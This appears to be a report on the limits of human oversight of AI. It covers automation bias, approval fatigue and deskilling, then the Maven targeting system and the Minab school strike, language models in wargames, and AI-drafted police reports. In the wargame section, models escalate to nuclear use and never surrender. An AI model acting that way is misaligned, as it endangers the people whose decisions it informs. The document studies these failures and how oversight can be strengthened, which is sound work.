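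People have died both when operators trusted automated systems too much and when they trusted them too little. In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn partly blame an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

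A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more errors from automation bias when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. A reviewer who has seen 500 good summaries in a row has little reason to read the next one closely.

### Anchoring

Mitchell and colleagues describe anchoring bias, in which a reviewer is more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if she sees it before forming her own.

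Anchoring is most dangerous when a model's output omits something or frames it in a slanted way. For example, a fraud investigator who reads a model's summary of a customer's file before checking the file will tend to look up the transactions that the summary mentions. If the model left out the one that mattered, every line she checks will be correct, and she may approve the summary.

In the aircraft experiments, respondents had to give their own answer before they saw any advice. In most offices, people see the system's draft first, so the experiments may understate how far people follow a system at work.

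### Approval fatigue and the arithmetic of review

Agents ask for permission to open files, run commands and send messages. Most requests are harmless, and users who click "approve" all day stop paying close attention. Mitchell and colleagues call this approval fatigue. A supervisor who handles 400 requests in an eight-hour shift without a break has 72 seconds to read each one, work out what it would do and decide whether to approve it.

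A simple multiplication shows how this affects a whole institution:

errors that pass = outputs × error rate × share missed

A hypothetical hospital uses a model to draft 1,000 letters a month. Serious errors appear in 2% of the letters, and reviewers miss 30% of those errors, so 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.30 = 6 bad letters go out each month. The developer then releases a better model that makes serious errors in only 1% of letters. Encouraged, the hospital expands its use to 10,000 letters a month without hiring more reviewers. The reviewers now have to rush and miss 70% of the errors, so 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.70 = 70 bad letters go out each month, even though the model has improved.

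The extra volume is only part of the reason, because the risk per letter has also risen slightly, from 0.6% to 0.7%. The reviewers got worse faster than the model got better. To keep the total number of missed errors at six, they would have to miss no more than 6% of the errors while checking ten times as many letters. If a careful check takes three minutes, 1,000 letters take 50 hours and 10,000 take 500. A team that still has only 50 hours can spend 18 seconds on each letter.

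Of the three quantities, the share of errors missed is usually the one managers know least about. They can count outputs and sometimes estimate an error rate, but nobody records the errors that reviewers miss. One way to measure this share is to plant known errors among the outputs. The formula also treats all errors alike, but reviewers presumably catch the absurd ones first, so the remaining errors will be the most believable.

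Reviewer fatigue could also make later models worse. Developers often train models on users' approvals, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that training on approvals from tired reviewers could reward confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would make the next reviewer even less careful. They do not claim to have observed this loop.

### Loss of situation awareness

Situation awareness means perceiving and understanding what is happening around a task. People acquire it while doing the work, so someone who only approves an agent's work has to build it separately.

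An agent preparing discharge prescriptions might ask the supervising pharmacist at step 40 to approve a change of drug. Whether the change is sensible depends on what the agent found and decided in the previous 39 steps. The record of those steps includes its reasoning, searches, results and several abandoned plans. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent produces such material faster than anyone can review it, and that the details are spread over components that may change or disappear.

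People cope with the work of review by taking shortcuts. In research that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced programmers who supervised coding agents assumed that the agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts are usually reasonable, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or its report conceals a failed step.

Supervisors who have lost track of what an agent is doing also respond more slowly in an emergency. In the time test, decision time has to include the minutes they need to find out what the agent has been doing. A deployer who measures response times in a drill, with staff who have just read the briefing, will underestimate how long a real response takes.

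### Deskilling

The best-known measurement of deskilling comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced a tool for spotting polyps in late 2021. The tool, which is not generative, marks suspicious tissue on the doctor's screen. Because the centres were taking part in a trial, it came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. This let the researchers compare how well doctors worked without the tool before and after its introduction.

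The study measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) or a cancer. In examinations done without the tool, the rate fell from 28.4% of 795 before the tool was introduced to 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, doctors would have found growths in about 184 of the 648 patients, but they found them in only 145. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

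The six-point figure is not settled, because the study was observational and the patients in the two periods differed. The later group was slightly younger, which would lower detection, but included more men, which would raise it. Adjusting for these differences did not remove the effect. Zhou (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for American gastroenterologists, that the study did not report withdrawal time (how long doctors took to draw the instrument back out), which can strongly affect what they find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed (0.062 before, 0.063 after). Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London also cautioned against concluding that AI alone had caused a loss of skill, in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

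Three months is a short time to lose a skill practised for decades, and a change of habit would also fit the data. Zhou cites an eye-tracking study in which viewers' eyes moved a shorter distance across the image when such a tool was running. Doctors used to having a tool point things out may search less widely even when it is off. A hospital could probably correct a habit faster than it could rebuild a skill, but either way its doctors would miss more when the tool was out of order. This matters for control because stopping a system is only safe if somebody can do the work without it.

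The study does not show how quickly people who review a language model's text lose their ability to write or judge it. Mitchell and colleagues are more worried about beginners, who may never acquire the skill.

### Blame without power

An approver can have full formal authority but almost none in practice. In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) uses imperial China to explain this. Emperors kept the right to decide, but they could not read every report from a vast territory and relied on others to sort and draft documents. Under the Tang dynasty, palace eunuchs began as messengers between the emperor and his commanders, but gained the power to choose which documents he saw first, and so which problems he treated as urgent. Niu argues that software that finds and ranks documents and drafts recommendations now occupies the same position.

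A credit officer, for example, might sign 200 loan files a day, each already summarised by a model and marked "approve" or "decline". Other people chose the model, the documents it retrieves and her daily target. She can agree with one click, but to disagree she has to read the original papers, write down her reasons and fall behind. Niu makes the general point that approving a polished draft takes less effort than reconstructing the record underneath it, so relying on the draft is the rational choice. If a loan turns out to be fraudulent, hers is the only human name in the log. She could have refused the file, but she had no practical way of knowing that she should.

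Mitchell and colleagues find the same imbalance in AI products, which come with instructions to double-check the output but offer almost nothing to help users do it. Under the EU AI Act, overseers of high-risk systems are expected to remain alert to automation bias. Kahn and colleagues argue that inquiries should not blame the operator's bias when standing procedures tell soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, because the fault lies with the senior people who wrote the procedures.

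Niu claims that capable bureaucracies hide AI failures. In data from several countries for 2016 to 2024, states with stronger and more digital administrations had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI industries. But the same pattern would appear if these states actually had fewer failures, and Niu presents the analysis only as a check on whether the idea is plausible.

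The account of the individual approver doesn't depend on those data. A deployer can check it directly by asking whether reviewers can see the original record, whether they have time to read it, and what happens to them when they refuse. Mitchell and colleagues would also remove output targets for reviewers and not let anyone who benefits from an approval do the review.

### Which remedies have evidence

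The most direct test of a remedy is a study from Lahore, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). In it, 72 doctors with AI training received six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half the doctors saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a score and a red, amber or green light based on the average rating of three language models from different families. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

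The result is encouraging but imprecise, and because the doctors received both cues together, it is impossible to tell which one helped. The lights also give doctors another machine output to defer to. If all three rating models miss the same error, a green light will appear beside a wrong answer and make doctors more likely to accept it.

Asking reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the output should prevent anchoring. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, offers some support for measures of this kind. It found that the most effective designs make people engage critically and verify independently. The aircraft experiments can't show whether answering first helps, because every respondent answered first. A doctor who works out a diagnosis before opening the model's version also saves little time, so hospitals are likely to reserve the measure for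 decisions where a mistake would be grave.

Planned friction means making approval deliberately harder at chosen moments. An agent might need a separate confirmation before any irreversible step, or the reviewer might have to state what evidence would change her mind. For agents, the most promising version reduces the number of approval requests by letting the agent take harmless actions freely and grouping related actions for review. Fewer requests leave more time for each, but Mitchell and colleagues did not test this version. They also mention early evidence that users dislike designs that reduce over-reliance. Having the AI explain itself, which many people would try first, is less dependable. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

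Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotation, shifts and enforced breaks for reviewers of AI agents. These measures are based on general knowledge about fatigue, and they report no trial with such reviewers.

The Polish study gives some reason to doubt that regular practice without the tool prevents deskilling. It included 648 examinations without the tool and 734 with it from the period after the tool arrived, and detection in the unassisted ones was lower than before that period. If the fall was real, working unaided on almost half of all cases did not prevent it. Deliberate exercises with feedback on what the doctor missed might do better, but the study did not include any.

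The evidence on training is also mixed. The doctors in the 2025 trial had taken a short course on questioning a model's output, but errors planted in that output still lowered their scores. West Point cadets, who also study AI, resisted bad advice better than the public did.

### When a person and a model do better together

Human review can still be worth keeping, because people and models tend to make different mistakes. A pair can in principle do better than either member alone if each catches what the other misses. Zhou summarises pooled results from 44 randomised trials of polyp-spotting tools, in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with the tool and 36.7% without. But when Stanford, Zhou's institution, tried such a tool for three months, the rates were 40.1% with it and 41.8% without, a difference that chance could explain. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?*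 (2026), the abstract of a talk about a series of physician studies, reports significant gains in diagnostic accuracy but continued vulnerability when the model errs.

Doctors who use a model should at least diagnose better than doctors working alone, but a randomised trial found no significant difference. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), fifty American doctors, half of them with access to GPT-4, diagnosed written cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without, while the model on its own scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors therefore gained almost nothing from a model that did better than they did. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and written cases leave out the examination and the conversation, where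 a doctor learns things that are not in the model's input. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a later randomised simulation, supports the view that the benefit depends on how a model's suggestions enter the doctor's work as well as on how good the model is.

A short calculation shows what a reviewer has to achieve. Let e be the model's error rate, c the share of errors that the reviewer catches and puts right, and w the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overturns. Review reduces the total number of errors only if

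e × c > (1 − e) × w

If 2% of a model's outputs are wrong and a reviewer corrects 70% of those, she fixes 1.4% of all outputs. She then adds more errors than she removes if she spoils more than about 1.4% of the correct outputs. As models improve, there are fewer errors to correct, so she has to be more selective about which outputs she changes.

The inequality counts every error as equally harmful, which is rarely true in the four settings. An officer who wrongly holds back a strike can usually order it later, but she can't undo the deaths if she wrongly approves it. When the harms are that unequal, a reviewer who rejects many sound recommendations may still be worth having if she also stops the bad ones.

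## Military targeting and planning

Many people work on a target before an American officer approves a planned air strike. Soldiers call the sequence, from the first intelligence to the launch, the kill chain. Much of it now runs through the Maven Smart System, a program made by the data company Palantir Technologies. US forces used Maven to plan the opening of the war with Iran in February 2026. On the first day of the war, two of their missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab.

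### From intelligence to strike

A strike on a fixed site goes through roughly these steps:

1. Intelligence analysts study imagery, intercepted signals and reports, and record in a database what each site is.
2. Imagery specialists and targeteers (the staff who turn intelligence into proposed targets) pick sites that serve the aims of the operation and work out their coordinates.
3. Planners rank the targets and match each one to a weapon.
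4. Lawyers and commanders review the proposals, and a commander approves or refuses them.
5. A crew launches the weapon.

A deliberate target is a site that military planners choose well in advance. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), a Semafor news article, describes how such targets usually reach a commander. US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, keeps a target list that has grown over decades, and military lawyers scrutinise it. Reviewers recheck each target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for computer vision software to compare new satellite images with old ones.

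Maven began as a Pentagon project to recognise objects in drone footage. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study for the civilian-harm monitor Airwars, reports that Google worked on the project at first but pulled out in 2018 after protests, and Palantir took over. The project led to the Maven Smart System, which puts more than 150 kinds of data on one screen. Planners use it after the initial intelligence has come in and before the later reviews. Preparing a list of proposed targets used to take staff hours. Before the attack on Iran, much of that work took several minutes, officials told Bloomberg, whose reconstruction appeared in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

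Maven also contains a large language model, Anthropic's Claude, and published accounts disagree about how much it does. According to Military Times, Claude ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike, while Maven as a whole classifies targets and recommends weapons. The same article cites a Washington Post report that the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti describes a much smaller role for Claude, scanning and summarising documents, and writes that language models are far from able to make targeting decisions.

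People keep more control when a model only summarises documents, because they still decide the order of the target list. A model that ranks targets influences which sites get attention first. The legal drafts carry a less obvious risk. If a school is wrongly recorded as a naval facility, the draft will contain a legal case for striking a naval facility. A lawyer who checks the reasoning will find nothing wrong with it, and automation bias makes a separate check of the facts less likely.

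Critics often cite Maven's poor accuracy at identifying objects. According to Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024, quoted by Military Times, Maven identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy falls below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Those figures are old and concern recognizing objects in images, so they have little bearing on a building whose position and supposed purpose had been in a database for years.

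### What happened in Minab

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School and its grounds on 28 February 2026. Bloomberg reports that the strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, and calls it the deadliest American targeting error of the century for children.

Other counts run from 156 to 182. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) gives the Minab prosecutor's April count of 156 dead: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child. Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reports at least 168. An early CNN story, republished by KSL as *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, reported 182, which equals the total of the 168 children and 14 teachers listed by the Turkish outlet Harici. The prosecutor's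 count is later than CNN's and the most detailed, but no independent body is known to have confirmed it.

The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and is not known to have published its findings. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that advisers to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth intended to withhold the findings until after the November midterms at the earliest. A Pentagon official replied that the investigation was ongoing, but officials involved in it had told Bloomberg that it had been nearly complete for months.

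The findings are therefore public only through officials who spoke to Bloomberg anonymously and said they could not share everything. Such sources can choose which failures to describe, and nobody outside can check their account against the report. Outside evidence, mainly satellite images of the site, does support some parts of their account.

The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, though according to Bloomberg's sources some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the missiles were American. In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. It concluded that the US had not done everything feasible to verify the target and that this failure "went beyond negligence". The mission's report is not binding, according to Hindustan Times.

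### How a school stayed on a target list

The database entry for the site was once correct, because the school building used to lie inside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, cited by Military Times, shows that a wall went up between the school and the compound sometime from 2013 to 2016. The school had separate entrances by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. It also had its own website. The naval base less than 100 yards away was still in use.

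In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and logged a remark about them, but the analyst's tool was not connected to the official target database, MIDB, so the remark never reached the people who planned strikes. The Decoder, summarising an earlier Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that staff later reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and the US Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

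Commanders may have had a more direct warning shortly before the war. Common Dreams relays a July CNN report in which three sources said senior officers received messages that the intelligence behind the target list was badly out of date. Two of the sources said the officers went ahead for the sake of "expediency", according to CNN's text on KEYT. Harici, a weaker source than the others, also reports that the database generated the warnings automatically and that a senior officer had to approve each addition to the strike list.

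This is hard to reconcile with The New Indian Express's summary of Bloomberg's account, in which confidence that the site was military stayed high at every stage. Both could be true if the warnings covered much of the list and did not single out Minab. An officer who sees "out of date" beside hundreds of entries learns that some are probably wrong, but not which. The proper response would have been to recheck them all or attack fewer of them, but the schedule made both difficult.

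### A thousand targets in a day

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the assault on Iran. The administration had ordered an overwhelming attack to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and officials told Bloomberg that this order left less time to finalise targets. According to The New Indian Express, planners had only days to assess and approve them.

No published source reports how long anyone spent on the school. If, for illustration, ten teams had worked around the clock for three days on 1,000 targets, each target would have received about 43 minutes of one team's time. That may be too little to re-examine a complicated site from scratch, but it is ample time to look up an address. Albergotti reports that Reuters found the school by searching Iranian business listings. The shortage of time therefore explains only part of the error. Someone also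 had to see it as their job to ask what the building was now used for.

After a drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians in August 2021, the Biden administration built up teams to prevent civilian harm. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes the programme, which began in 2022 and called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. The Trump administration ended it in 2025. Bloomberg's sources say that Hegseth cut the staff of several such teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and that Centcom's team went from ten people to one. Nobody from that team reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine but were not compulsory, and commanders had decided to leave the team out of planning. Bloomberg adds that a review might not have raised any doubts about the site.

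Target vetting, a check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, is optional under US doctrine. The Decoder reports that one former senior intelligence official found it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. It remains unclear whether Centcom carried it out.

Officials told Bloomberg that some Centcom personnel expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but the officials could not explain where that expectation came from. Palantir says it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for what goes into Maven. They added that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them.

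This expectation is the part of Bloomberg's account most relevant to human oversight of AI. Staff thought the software was checking for old data, the supplier thought it had never promised such a check, and the check did not happen. A reviewer who believes the software has already looked for old data will reasonably spend her few minutes on something else. A deployer can prevent this kind of mistake with little effort by writing down which checks the system does and does not perform, then testing it on a target whose record is known to be wrong.

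Some military writers argue that speed weakens human judgment even when every formal check stays in place. In *Losing the Loop*, an essay from the US National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) make much the same argument about military operators that Niu makes about officials, which is that whoever ranks and filters the information determines much of the decision. They offer no data for this, and Minab is only weak evidence for it, because people made the wrong classification. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 also warned that human approval might not be enough, according to Oliverio (2026), *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

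### Human error or over-reliance on AI

Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, blame humans. They say intelligence staff either missed the changes in the satellite images or noticed them and didn't correct the database. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because software can take in far more information than analysts. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that the missiles had almost certainly gone to the coordinates they were given. He had no inside knowledge, but the Pentagon officials' later account matches his claim. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

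The officials involved in the inquiry list over-reliance on AI as one of several causes, alongside old intelligence, haste and the loss of civilian-harm staff. They do not claim that Maven invented a target. Their account came out six months after Albergotti's and draws on people who took part in the investigation, so it deserves more weight on what happened inside Centcom. It is still second-hand, and the Pentagon, which ran the inquiry, has reasons to spread the blame.

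The two accounts conflict less than they appear to in the headlines. Staff created the error and left it in the database. Maven then carried it into a list of recommended first-day targets, and some of its users thought it would have warned them. Software can contribute to an accident in this way even when it works exactly as its maker intended. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a neglected career and said that by 2017 he could hardly find people to fill the posts.

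Nothing published so far settles whether the school would have survived without Maven. The entry was wrong before Palantir's software processed it, and a slower, manual process might have sent the same coordinates to the same ship. But staff working by hand could hardly have prepared so many targets in the time they had, and a smaller first wave might have left the site for a later day or given reviewers more time to examine it. No public source shows what Claude did with the Minab entry, so the strike is evidence about an AI-assisted targeting process but only weak evidence about language models.

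### Where the control loop broke

The failure began in sensing, when an analyst saw the change on the ground but the observation never reached the database that the planners consulted. Every later review relied on the same entry there, so having many reviewers gave little protection. Suppose each of four reviewers has a 30% chance of missing a wrong classification. If they check independently, all four will miss it only 0.8% of the time (0.3⁴). If they all rely only on the same record, they will tend to miss it together, and the later reviews will add almost nothing to the first.

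If CNN's sources are right, decision-making also failed, because senior officers knew the list was unreliable and could have removed the doubtful entries or postponed the strikes on them. The intervention link was never tested, because nobody tried to stop this strike.

Whether anyone had lost control depends on whose control is meant. The commanders who set the pace could still have prevented the strike by slowing down, but they did not. A reviewer near the end of the chain was in a much worse position, with a thousand targets to get through, a record marked "military" and perhaps a mistaken belief that Maven had checked for old data. Like the credit officer with 200 loan files a day, she could refuse but had little chance of knowing when she should.

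Since the strike, Palantir has added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. They repair part of the sensing failure, but only if they can check sources outside the target database, because comparing an old entry with itself won't reveal that it is out of date. They also give reviewers more reason to rely on Maven, which makes it more important that reviewers know what it misses.

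### Maven in Somalia

Shabibi's study, published in November 2026, tries to assess whether AI makes targeting more or less dangerous to civilians in general, which a single strike cannot show. According to the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, the US brought Maven's computer vision, image-recognition software with no language model, to Somalia in December 2017. The study compares Airwars' records of alleged American strikes there in the two years before and the two years after.

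Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the counts:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike (calculated) | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the rise came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the increase in strikes accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect more deaths per strike. Maven would be expected to increase the number of strikes, because its purpose includes finding more targets and hitting them sooner.

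The change in the rules could also explain them. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Lower-level commanders could now approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. The rule change came about nine months before Maven arrived, so the period before Maven includes both strict and loose rules, while the period after it has only loose ones. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Without that information, nobody can separate the effect of the software from the effect of the rule change.

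The study therefore gives no good reason to think that Maven caused the additional deaths. It does count against the claim that AI was already making strikes safer, since the Somali figures show no sign of that. Palantir says Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians. The Pentagon could test that claim by comparing strikes with and without Maven in the same months and under the same rules, and probably only the Pentagon has the records to do so.

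Shabibi also describes a case from Syria where the software's role is clearer. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The only survivor, a farm labourer named Barakat, told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been on their way home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim. If his account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was treating it as a threat. Better detection would not have prevented that mistake, and without the software the commander might never have known the vehicle was there.

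### Language models in simulated crises

People whom Albergotti quotes say Palantir expects language models to do more operational planning, including suggesting strategies. No public record shows how a model's advice has affected a real international crisis, so researchers have used wargames to study the question.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is an early and much-cited experiment with five models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, an untuned version of GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. In each simulation, a single model ran eight imaginary countries and chose their actions each turn from a list that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models escalated at times in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to get into arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The untuned GPT-4, which had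 not been trained to follow instructions safely, behaved worst. All five models are now obsolete, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games. All-out nuclear war was rare. No model surrendered or gave in fully to its opponent, even when losing badly, though some reduced the level of violence.

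These results are a poor guide to what a model would do in a real headquarters. Twenty-one games between three models make a small sample, and newer models have since replaced all three. The game listed nuclear options on a ladder of possible moves, which may encourage players to escalate, and no lives were at stake. The models may have played as characters in a thriller would. Payne did not run the same game with human players, so the 95% figure cannot show that the models were more warlike than people would have been. The models also decided alone, whereas a real government would have advisers, allies and officers who might object.

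In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained when there was no fixed end but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline. Planners who had tested it only without a deadline would have expected it to stay restrained in a crisis.

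## Police reports, intelligence and investigations

At Minab, every reviewer relied on the same outdated database entry. Police work also depends on written records, and generative AI now writes some of them. According to Relins and Birks, its promoters offer it to police for drafting reports, summarising intelligence and sorting incoming demand. Staff adopt it on their own about as often as forces introduce it formally, so a chief constable may not know where it is being used.

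Investigators also want help searching case files. For *Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement*, Nowack, Alrajeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 investigators at a British agency about a planned tool. The investigators said they had more data than they could process and wanted less exposure to distressing material. They also expected to validate the tool's output themselves, which is hard to do without looking at the material.

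Relins and Birks warn that a model may describe one ethnic group's behaviour as "aggressive" and another's as "distressed". A model that sorts referrals could also push one kind of crime down the queue without any individual referral looking wrong.

### How one sentence gains authority

Suppose an officer tells a driver, "So the bag was in your car, and you knew what was in it." The driver says "yeah, yeah" while waiting for a chance to speak, then explains that the bag is his cousin's. A program drafts the report from the officer's body-camera audio and writes, "He admitted knowing what was in the bag."

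The officer reads the draft at the end of her shift. She remembers the bag and him saying "yeah", so she signs, and the sentence becomes a police officer's account of what she heard.

A prosecutor then reads the signed report and finds an admission, which makes the case look strong. Watching the recording would take 40 minutes, and she has other files, so she charges the suspect without watching it. If he accepts a plea deal, the recording may never be played in court. If the case goes to trial, the officer rereads her report months later to refresh her memory and testifies that he admitted it. A defence lawyer can ask whether the officer or the software chose the word "admitted", but by then the officer may not know.

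Correcting the error gets harder at each step, even though the recording still exists and anyone who plays it can hear the driver mention his cousin. The officer could have deleted one line, but after a conviction a court would have to reopen the case. Kate Chatfield of the California Public Defenders Association, quoted in a California State Senate press release, said that police narratives too often "become the default truth".

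The driver's case is hypothetical. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, raised the ambiguous "yeah" as a question about such software but did not report a wrongful charge resulting from one. Such a charge would be hard to recognise if no copy of the draft survived.

### Draft One and the missing drafts

EFF was referring to Draft One, a program from Axon Enterprise, which also sells Tasers and body cameras to thousands of police agencies. Draft One transcribes body camera audio and uses a variant of ChatGPT to turn the transcript into a narrative. According to Axon's *Draft One Product Card*, a draft is ready within five minutes of the end of an incident.

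The program did not use the video when EFF (2025) investigated it, so it left bracketed gaps for officers to add what they saw. Officers could fill in the gaps or delete them. They then signed a statement that they had reviewed the text and made it consistent with their recollection, and pasted the text into their report. The draft disappeared when they closed the window.

The logs that EFF examined recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed the statement, but not which words came from the software. An Axon product manager told customers this was "by design", because the company did not want to "create more disclosure headaches" for them. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, could not list their AI-assisted reports. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office found more than 3,000 from a period of about four months, but only because each one carried a disclosure that staff could search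 for. Axon had also told one police department about a bug that had, at least three times, let officers bypass a safeguard against submitting unread drafts.

*Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used* (Belanger, 2025), an article on the technology site Ars Technica, includes Axon's reply. The company said that a human officer must edit, review and approve every report, that an unalterable audit trail records each use, and that agencies could now export usage figures. It also said that Draft One mirrors the long-standing police practice of keeping the final report and discarding the edits.

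The last point is also true of an officer's own drafts, but a lawyer can question an officer about a sentence she wrote and then deleted. Nobody can cross-examine the model, so its draft is the best evidence of what it contributed. The product manager's own words support EFF's main finding, although EFF describes the product in hostile terms and wants police to stop using AI for reports.

That finding may now be out of date for some agencies. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) lists an "Original AI-generated draft retention report" among its auditing functions. A force that uses the product should confirm that the system is keeping its drafts, because it can't recover any that weren't saved.

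Prosecutors can also intervene at the charging stage. In King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, they have refused to accept any police narrative produced with AI. This refusal protects defendants only if officers disclose that they used AI.

### What California's law makes traceable

California's SB 524, signed in October 2025, deals with the missing drafts directly. According to the legislation tracker PolicyRisk, every law enforcement agency in the state must have a policy under which:

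- a report made with AI names each program used and states prominently that AI wrote it "either fully or in part";
- the officer or staff member who prepared the report signs to verify that they reviewed it and that the facts are true;
- the agency keeps the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the final report;
- an audit trail identifies who used the AI and what video or audio went into the report.

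The law also provides that an AI draft is not the officer's statement, so a lawyer can't treat a sentence the officer deleted as something she once claimed. Utah's SB 180, also passed in 2025, requires a disclaimer and a check for accuracy. EFF points out that the Californian law also makes departments keep the first draft and bans vendors from selling or sharing the information police give the AI.

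California's rules would help the driver a good deal. His lawyer could compare the first draft with the signed report, find "admitted" in both, and conclude that the word came from the software. She could then use the audit trail to find the recording and hear the "yeah" in context.

She could still miss an error introduced in a later draft. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill defines a first draft as the "initial" narrative produced solely by AI. If an officer generates a second draft, the wrong word may appear only in that one. The agency could meet the requirement by keeping only the first, and the comparison would then make it look as if the officer had added the word herself. Keeping every generated version would prevent this at little cost.

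An unedited draft also doesn't show whether the officer signed it without reading or read it carefully and found nothing to correct. An agency could learn more from many reports together. If officers change nothing in 95% of drafts, but supervisors who check a sample of reports against the recordings find errors in 10%, at least half of the reports with errors were never edited.

SB 524 covers official reports that an officer signs, but much of what police write is other material, such as briefings, research notes and threat assessments. In England, an AI error entered a document of this kind, and the force took months to find its source.

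### The invented football match

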